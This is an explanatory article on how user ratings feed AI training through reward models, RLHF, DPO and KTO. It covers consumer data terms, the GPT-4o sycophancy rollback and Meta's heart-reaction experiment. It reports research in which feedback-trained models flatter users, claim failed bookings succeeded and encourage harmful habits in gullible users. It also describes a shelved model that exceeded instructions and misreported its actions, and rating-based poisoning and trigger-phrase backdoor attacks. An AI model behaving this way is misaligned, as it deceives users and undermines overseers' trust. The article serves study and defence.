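# User feedback in AI training: how small individual signals add up, and who is responsible for the result

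## How ratings and usage data reach a model's training

In AI training, user feedback is any reaction to a model's answer that a developer can use to change the model. It includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, emoji reactions, choices between two answers, and behaviour that users don't intend as a rating, such as continuing a conversation. Developers once collected this feedback mainly from small groups of hired raters, but they now also collect it from very large numbers of the public. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, at 700 million in August 2025.

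A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Further training turns it into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company does this. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

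People cannot read and score every answer during a training run, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge an answer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained that developers had rarely published their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, although these models bring particular people's values into the system.

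### One thumbs-up, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a letter to a landlord and clicks the thumbs-up on the draft. The company logs the click with the conversation around it. Two papers by Meta's engineers describe what can happen next. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers heart reactions in Meta AI, the company's general assistant.

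The log is far too large to train on in full. Nie and colleagues first discard conversations that fail privacy and safety checks. They then remove near-duplicate prompts and adjust the mix so that, for instance, at least 10% of the sample is opening exchanges and no single character supplies more than 3%. These steps may remove a given thumbs-up before it reaches training.

If the rating survives, it becomes a training example for a reward model. In the work of Han and colleagues, users left a heart on only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. The team built a set of one million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. Each example holds the conversation so far, the answer, and a label of 1 if the user left a heart or 0 if not. An answer that someone read and liked but did not react to is therefore labeled 0. The team retrained a fairly small language model on this set to estimate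 the probability that a new answer would earn a heart. Training merges the letter's rating with a million other examples into small changes to the model's parameters. The model then scores answers for people who have never written to a landlord.

When the feedback is a choice between two answers, developers commonly fit the reward model with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, in conversation *x*, is

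$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, a lead of three about 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. (For single clicks, with no second answer to compare, the same function σ turns one score into the probability of a click.)

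The formula has no term for who made each choice. If 60 people in 100 prefer the warmer of two answers and 40 prefer the drier one, the best fit scores the warmer answer about 0.4 higher. The choices of the 40 only make that gap smaller, and a chatbot trained for high scores will lean towards warmth with all 100 people.

Nie and colleagues then use the scores to train the chatbot. They have a model write several answers to a real user's prompt and, if the highest-scoring one passes a threshold, add it to the examples that the next version learns to imitate. They tried five user signals and kept two for this selection: the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user continues the conversation.

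Reinforcement learning can use such scores directly. Han and colleagues combined three reward models, weighting helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three otherwise identical versions of the chatbot. They also penalised the chatbot for drifting far from its starting point. Engineers choose these weights, and OpenAI wrote that the choice of reward signals and their relative weighting shapes the behaviour that training produces. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs data as a new reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic (given to flattering and agreeing with users at their expense).

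Some methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers and trains the chatbot to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen earlier copy of itself. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), based on the two psychologists' work on how people value gains and losses, needs only single answers marked good or bad, such as with a thumbs up or down. It makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, also compared with a frozen copy. Nie and colleagues used DPO as a small patch between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to make urgent fixes to safety and style.

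The company also uses ratings to decide which version to release. Han and colleagues ran their heart-predictor on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts for ten versions of the chatbot, and its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates at which users gave hearts in live tests. Meta can therefore reject a version that would earn fewer hearts before the public sees it. However, none of the ten had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation does not show how well the predictor works on a chatbot trained to score highly on it.

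Promising versions go into an A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different models and the company compares their reactions. Nie and colleagues typically gave the new model and the old one 10% of traffic each for a week. They measured how regularly users engaged ("breadth") and, among those who engaged, how much ("depth"). OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The company then releases the winning model to all users and logs their conversations with it for the next round. Meta's characters went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, the last eight after the public launch.

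### Paid raters, end users and what their reactions mean

Early RLHF relied on a small number of paid raters, who judged answers under written guidelines. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) called this a "tyranny of the crowdworker". They found that projects typically used fewer than 100 raters, mostly in the United States, and that roughly 20 workers had supplied 80% of the material in one well-known dataset.

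End users' reactions are attractive by comparison because they are free, plentiful, and come from the people the product is for. Han and colleagues emphasize the last advantage, and argue that raters following a manual express the priorities of whoever wrote it. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* also cites the breadth and diversity of real conversations, and gives learning from aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an example. Kirk and colleagues consider the users' side, and list the effort of giving feedback as a form of "extractive volunteer labour".

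Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, relied less on user signals than Han and colleagues did. They found the signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they made trained raters' judgments the primary reward and gave user signals a supporting role. Han and colleagues report that people seldom leave a heart on a refusal, so the model that predicted hearts gave lower scores to correct refusals. Filtering the data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to counter this effect.

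Some of these signals are explicit, such as thumbs, emoji, written comments, or a choice between two answers. Others are implicit, and the company infers a judgment from what the user does next, such as continuing, asking for the answer again, or coming back the next day. Han and colleagues compared explicit reactions with return visits. A ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts among a new user's first-day reactions was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The team controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but this is still a correlation. People who were going to like the product anyway may both click more and return more.

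Implicit signals are harder to interpret. Nie and colleagues count it in an answer's favour if the user writes again within ten minutes, but people also write again because the answer was wrong. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models on these follow-up messages, which they say developers typically discard. Their method shows the model the user's follow-up and checks which words of the original answer become less probable. In their example, a user who wanted only a yes or no on whether water is wet gets a full sentence and complains. After seeing the complaint, the model gives the extra words a lower probability, and training then makes those words less likely even when there is no complaint to see. After training on 14,000 logged conversations, one small open model, Qwen3-8B, raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0,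 a standard test of chat quality, from 49.3% to 51.9%. The gain is modest, but the method needed no ratings, so users who never rate an answer can still supply training data.

### What the consumer terms allow

King and colleagues read 28 documents covering the chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default, though for Amazon they had to rely on a notice in the chatbot's interface. Business customers' data generally stays out of training unless they opt in.

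Most of this still applies under the 2026 terms. OpenAI uses data from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans for training by default, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. Users can turn this off in the settings, but only for new conversations. Microsoft lets users of its Copilot chatbot opt out at any time. Under the October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, training depends on a setting named Keep activity, which users can turn off. Google stated in March 2025 that the setting, then named Gemini Apps Activity, was on by default for adults.

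Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the exception until 2025 because it trained on consumer chats only if users opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training and asked new users to choose at sign-up. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if the user declines. The company presents this as giving users a choice, but Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) classed it as opt-out because the revised policy permits training unless the user disables the setting. Anthropic's summary of its July 2026 changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, repeated that users control how their conversations are used.

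Meta has offered the least choice. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta trained on chats with its AI and let only users in Brazil and Europe opt out, though it promised not to train in future on chats that users delete. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced the practice's extension to the European Union the following spring, with a right for people to object to the use of their public data. King and colleagues found no clear opt-out in Meta's general policies of May 2025.

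OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat ratings differently from chats. At all three, a single rating can release far more text for training than the user had in mind, even if the user has opted out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates a response with a thumb, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a user with Google's setting off sends feedback, Google also receives the last 24 hours of chats, which it may use to improve its models and keep for up to three years. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it after removing the link to the user's identity, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*.

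### The collective-action problem

The person with the landlord did nothing wrong. Their click was honest, and the next version of the chatbot would have been practically the same without it. But the heart-predictor, or its equivalent for thumbs, has learned only from such clicks and from people not clicking. When many of these signals favor the same thing, such as reassurance, the chatbot comes to favor it with everyone, including people who never rated an answer and people who would have given the opposite rating.

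Users who click a rating don't see the other ratings, the weight that engineers give them, or the outcome of the A/B test. They are asked only whether they liked a particular answer, not whether chatbots in general should be more reassuring. Opting out removes one person's data but barely changes the total. This is a collective-action problem, in which individually harmless acts add up to a result that affects everybody and that no one can change alone. The company can see the total and decides how much it counts, but the clicks come from users, who never chose the resulting chatbot.

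## How much one person's rating counts

How much one rating counts depends on how many other ratings affect the same choice. If a million people have rated the same kind of answer, one more rating changes almost nothing. But a few people's ratings can have a large effect if almost nobody else has rated the topic, or if the chatbot can tell those people apart from other users and answer them differently.

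### Why single ratings vanish and a shared bias does not

Suppose one million users each compare a flattering answer with a candid one, and 51% prefer the flattering answer. Even if users had no preference and chose at random, the result would rarely be exactly 50%. The typical size of this chance error (the standard error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1{,}000{,}000}} = 0.0005$$

or 0.05 percentage points. The tilt towards flattery is a full point, or 20 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With 10,000 ratings the same tilt would be two standard errors, and with 100 nobody could tell it from noise.

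Random errors cancel because about as many users tap the flattering answer by mistake as tap the candid one. A shared bias is a small tilt common to many people's ratings, and collecting more data only makes it clearer. Most users don't need to have the bias for it to affect the result. If 98% of users choose at random and 2% always choose the flattering answer, that answer gets 51% of the choices, the same as if every user chose it 51% of the time.

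The reward model then turns these choices into scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 51% preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, between the two answers' scores. Training the chatbot on the scores can make the effect of this small gap much larger.

Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting from its starting point, as Meta's engineers did. A common measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the trained model gives every answer the same probability as the starting model and grows as the two move apart. Training looks for the model π that maximises

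$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where *r* is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and β is the price of drift. With a high β the chatbot stays close to where it began, and with a low β it will move a long way for a small gain in reward. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With only two possible answers, the odds of the flattering one are its starting odds times $e^{0.04/\beta}$. If the chatbot starts at even odds, it ends up here:

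| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 55 | 98% |

At β = 1, the chatbot's rate of flattery exactly matches the share of users who preferred it. At β = 0.01, the chatbot flatters almost everyone, although 49% of users preferred candour.

If one user switches from the flattering answer to the candid one, the reward gap shrinks by 0.000004, and the chatbot's 98% chance of giving the flattering answer falls by about 0.0007 percentage points. It would take 10,000 such switches to bring the chatbot back to even odds.

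*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result. (Its β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means stronger optimisation.) Under weak optimisation, agreement with users' false beliefs increases if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher, on average, than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the average, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

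They also measured how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then drew several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less often on the rest, so optimisation can also make a model more truthful if the reward favours truth.

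The example with a million users idealises several things:

- It assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Real training stops earlier, and the model may be unable to represent the optimum at all.
- The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Doubling all scores has the same effect as halving β, so 0.01 is not a strong or weak setting in itself.
- Even starting odds make the shift large. If the chatbot begins by flattering only 1% of the time, it ends at about 2% with β = 0.05 and 36% with β = 0.01. Shapira and colleagues likewise found that the effect almost disappears when the starting model is already confident of its answer.
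- There is only one reward. A second reward that favoured candour by 0.04 would cancel the tilt completely. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would do this, but it requires software that reliably recognises when an answer endorses a false belief.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as end users do. Someone with a misconception is likely to prefer the answer that confirms it, while a separate rater may not share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests another possible source, changes in the raters' own state, and proposes an audit to detect it.

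### When the model can tell users apart

In the example, the 49% who prefer candour at least keep the reward gap small. They lose this influence if the chatbot can give one answer to them and another to everyone else.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained for safety. A second language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. In each round, the team treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained on them with KTO, and collected new conversations with the updated model. There were four settings:

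- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as gambling or drinking. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed and users could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of it.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
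- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user rewarded them, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The team therefore made only some therapy users "gameable", so that harmful answers could win their approval. The model had background notes with hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and still gave the others appropriate advice.

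How the team selected training examples may explain part of this. They collected 160 conversations per round and kept ten as positive examples. Gameable users, at two percent, accounted for about three of the 160 conversations, so they could supply nearly a third of the positive examples if those conversations received the top ratings. The other users' feedback did not counteract this, because it taught the model how to treat a different kind of person.

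The hint could also be unrelated to gullibility. In another experiment, half the users were gameable, and the only hint was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In a further version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could infer the type of user only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others, so some users received harmful advice because of other people's feedback.

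Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They then had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model went from lying about bookings to steering users away from making them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users.

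The authors acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that lead to better ratings later in the conversation. They did not use real users because repeated deployment would be costly and, in these settings, ethically questionable. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does, and they argue that this only requires some small group of users to give feedback of this kind. Their argument is reasonable, but the 2% result also depends on the model having usable clues about who belongs to that group. An assistant that remembers its users has many such clues, while a model trained on feedback from paid raters usually has none.

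*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) extended the work to 11 open models in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and political settings. Half of the users were gameable, so the study did not test whether 2% is enough. Larger models did less harm in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in the advice (0.81) and political (0.72) settings. When the researchers told the models in the advice setting that they were therapists, larger models no longer did more harm. The results came close to those in the therapy setting only after the researchers also removed differences in writing style between the two groups of users. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at identifying which users want validation.

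Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different training method, which compares several answers to the same prompt instead of picking the best conversations from a large pool. They argue that picking from a pool lets a rare harmful answer into training if one user rates it highly, while their method mostly reinforces what the model already tends to write. The influence of a few unusual users may therefore depend on the training method. The feedback was again simulated, and a second language model often disagreed with the simulated ratings.

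Even kind feedback can have bad effects. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained a model to give, without seeing a user's comment, the answer it would have given after seeing the comment, and repeated this over many rounds. The method resembles the training on follow-up messages by Kleine Buening and colleagues. The model, Qwen3 14B, initially gave safe answers to all 20 harmful requests used in training, and a simulated user praised its first refusals. Yet its compliance with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests rose from 31% to as much as 64%. The higher figure comes from the stage of training with the worst results, which the team selected for that reason. Training on randomly chosen harmless prompts did not have this effect. The method differs from training on ratings, but the result shows that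 feedback can move a model in a direction the person giving it did not intend.

### False claims planted through ratings

Some users may try to change the model on purpose. This is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate planting of bad training examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined what such a user could achieve with ordinary access. The user can write prompts and rate the answers, but cannot write the answers or edit the training data directly.

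The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an older open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 were malicious and the rest came from a standard feedback dataset. In one experiment, the malicious ratings supported a false claim about an invented animal. The model chose the false statement in 5% of two-option questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities might not reveal the problem.

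The lower figure, 51%, is about what a model would get by guessing between two options, so the attack had removed the model's preference for the true statement without clearly establishing the false one. The effect was weaker still on open-ended questions about the animal or the financial news, where models trained on datasets of this size gave their original answers. In a preliminary experiment with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers.

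Insecure programming was an exception. After training with 200 malicious examples, the model wrote code with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, malicious ratings pose a greater risk to a model's habits than to its knowledge.

The effect also depends on the training method. Hillel and colleagues report much lower figures under DPO, 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended ones, although they call the effect comparable.

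A 10% share of malicious examples would be hard to reach at a large company. Meta's training set for predicting hearts had one million examples, so an attacker would need 100,000 of them. The 200 malicious examples in the main experiments would make up 0.02%. Companies may also filter the data and combine user ratings with other rewards, as Meta's teams did. Hillel and colleagues say they could not evaluate the safeguards of commercial systems. Their study shows that ratings alone can plant false claims and bad habits in small models, but not that one person could do this to a major chatbot.

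### Number or proportion

When Hillel and colleagues tested an attack using false financial news, its success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples and much less on their proportion. With only 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false claim 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. Ordinary ratings therefore diluted the malicious ones less than the objection about the 10% share assumes.

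In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

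The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the results were similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

These findings are compatible with the first example, in which one rating in a million had no visible effect, because the influence of a few examples depends on what the rest of the data covers. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so it gives the model no reason to respond to the phrase normally. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own result. The malicious examples all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other matters and don't counteract this. In the flattery example, every rating bears on the same choice, so if an attacker added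 250 votes for flattery to the million, flattery's share would rise only from 51% to 51.01%.

The effect of a group of ratings depends on their share of the total when many other ratings bear on the same behavior, but on their absolute number when there is hardly any other relevant data. An attacker would find it hard to make a popular chatbot more or less flattering in general, but might find it much easier to change what it writes about an obscure product.

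Souly and colleagues studied only behaviours attached to a trigger. Further training on clean data weakened one of these behaviours, and they did not test whether behaviours planted in the first stage survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also placed complete texts in the training data, whereas a user who rates answers can only choose among what the model writes.

An earlier study shows that the amplification described above can start from a small group of malicious examples. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs of answers to two public preference datasets so that models would mention a chosen company or group favourably or unfavourably. The added pairs equalled 1% to 5% of the original data. Reward models trained on this data preferred the planted kind of answer to the one people had originally chosen in 80% to 95% of comparisons.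 One round of training against these reward models doubled the frequency of such mentions in most experiments, and further rounds generally increased it. This attack also required more access than a user has, since the attacker inserted whole pairs and wrote at least one of the two answers in each.

### Who rates, and on which topics

The million users in the first example each gave one rating, but real participation is uneven. The 0.1% figure for hearts in Meta AI is a share of messages, so it does not measure how many people react or how often each person does.

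A small difference in people's willingness to rate can reverse a result. Suppose that 48% of a million users prefer the flattering answer and 52% the candid one. If 0.12% of the first group and 0.10% of the second submit a rating, the company receives 576 ratings for flattery and 520 for candour. The 48% minority looks like a 53% majority. Collecting more ratings does not correct this, because the users who prefer flattery are still more likely to rate.

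Frequent raters also count for more, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives every rating equal weight, no matter who gave it. If one rater in 100 gives 100 ratings and the other 99 give one each, that rater supplies about half the data. A few paid raters dominated a well-known dataset in this way. A company can limit this by capping how much any one person contributes, as Nie and colleagues capped each character's share of their sample. A cap does not stop raters from deliberately exaggerating to gain influence, so that problem needs a different remedy.

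Uneven participation matters most for rare topics. Suppose only 100 people have rated answers about an unusual illness, and they split 51 to 49 in favour of the reassuring answer. The reward gap is again 0.04, and at β = 0.01 the chatbot again reassures 98% of the time. But with so few raters, one switched rating makes the split 50 to 50 and lowers the share of reassuring answers to 50%, and a second lowers it to 2%. If only one person has rated the pair of answers, the formula has no finite best fit, because a wider gap always makes that person's choice more probable. Developers have to keep the gap from growing without limit, for example by ending training early.

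In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied the extreme case of a model with only one user. Small models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters worked for a simulated user by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one experiment with online shopping tasks, a separate model judged success from the user's reactions. It counted polite reactions to failure, such as thanks for trying, as approval. Three of the five models in this experiment collapsed after the first night of training on these mistakes, which no other users' reactions could correct.

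A better judge of reactions kept four of five models close to the best achievable performance for two weeks. It rarely counted a failure as a success, but it also supplied few training examples, and by day 60 the models had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work. In another experiment, customers could not see whether the assistant had completed their task. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures that customers had thanked the assistant for. Kongsilp's models are far smaller than a commercial chatbot and learned from far less data. The closest parallel in a large system is a topic on which very few people give feedback and none of them can check the answer.

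On such topics, a large reward model's scores also depend on ratings of other subjects, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. This can reduce the influence of one careless rater, but it can also bring in a bias that many raters share. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned on one kind of problem consistently carried over to related problems, and often to very different settings. A chatbot that has learned from millions of ratings to reassure people about everyday worries may therefore also reassure someone with an unusual illness, even if nobody with that illness has rated an answer.

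## What happened when companies trained chatbots on user reactions

OpenAI and Meta have both trained widely used chatbots on their users' reactions and published accounts of the results. The three best-documented cases are OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, Meta's experiment with heart reactions, and the 15 versions of Meta's AI characters. In each case the company got more of the reactions it wanted, but also behaviour that it did not want and no user had asked for, such as flattery, premature goodbyes and too many emoji.

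### OpenAI's sycophantic update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025. OpenAI regularly updated the model's personality and helpfulness by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, how the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, and how recent its data was. The feedback change included the new reward signal based on thumbs ratings.

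For their New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) used interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to reconstruct the decision to release the update. Engineers made many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day.

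Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tested HH and felt it was off because it tried too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's milder account is that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but worried more about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company released the model because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

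The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, to reduce the flattery, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

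The complaints do not necessarily contradict the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to OpenAI's most vocal users, so most people may have liked the flattery. People may also have liked each answer on its own and objected only when they noticed the pattern. An A/B test based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return visits cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Several causes and an early diagnosis

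OpenAI's explanation became more complicated within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. On 2 May it gave a fuller account with several causes, which it called an "early assessment". It now believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

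Other accounts differ in emphasis. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Say the primary reward puts a flattering answer one point behind a candid one, and each of three changes moves the flattering answer up by 0.4. (Memory and fresher data are not really rewards, so this is a simplification.) With even starting odds and a price of drift β of 0.1, the formula from the previous section gives these results:

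| Changes included | Flattering answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| One | −0.6 | 0.2% |
| Two | −0.2 | 12% |
| Three | +0.2 | 88% |

An engineer who tested each change alone would see almost no flattery, because the problem arose from combining them. OpenAI also tested the combined model before release, but it missed the problem because none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

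The version that OpenAI restored also gives reason to doubt that the thumbs signal was the only cause. This version, called GG, dated from late March, before the April update introduced the signal. Yet Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted had become too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

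User reactions may have shaped GG in other ways. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, so users seem to have been rewarding something other than ability.

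Retraining the April model without the thumbs signal and measuring its flattery again could show how much the signal mattered. Neither of OpenAI's statements reports such a test.

### The promise to block launches

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as those involving hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

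Public evidence of how OpenAI has kept this promise is limited. The next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The goal shows that the company still treated return visits as a measure of success, though it does not break the promise.

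A clearer case came in September 2026, when OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, attributed the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI shelved the model because it could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done.

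Misreporting is a form of deception, which the promise covered, so a behaviour problem did block this launch. But the reported reasons did not involve flattery or testers disagreeing with favourable user reactions. The promise would be harder to keep if users loved a model and only a few experts distrusted it, as in April 2025.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once. Han and colleagues at Meta ran a cleaner experiment with three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight given to hearts (Meta's "Love" reactions). They randomly assigned each user to one version and recorded reactions to at least a million prompts per version.

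| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the rate of hearts (live test) | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a 28% rise means roughly 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. Everyone in that test group got the changed chatbot, including people who left no hearts.

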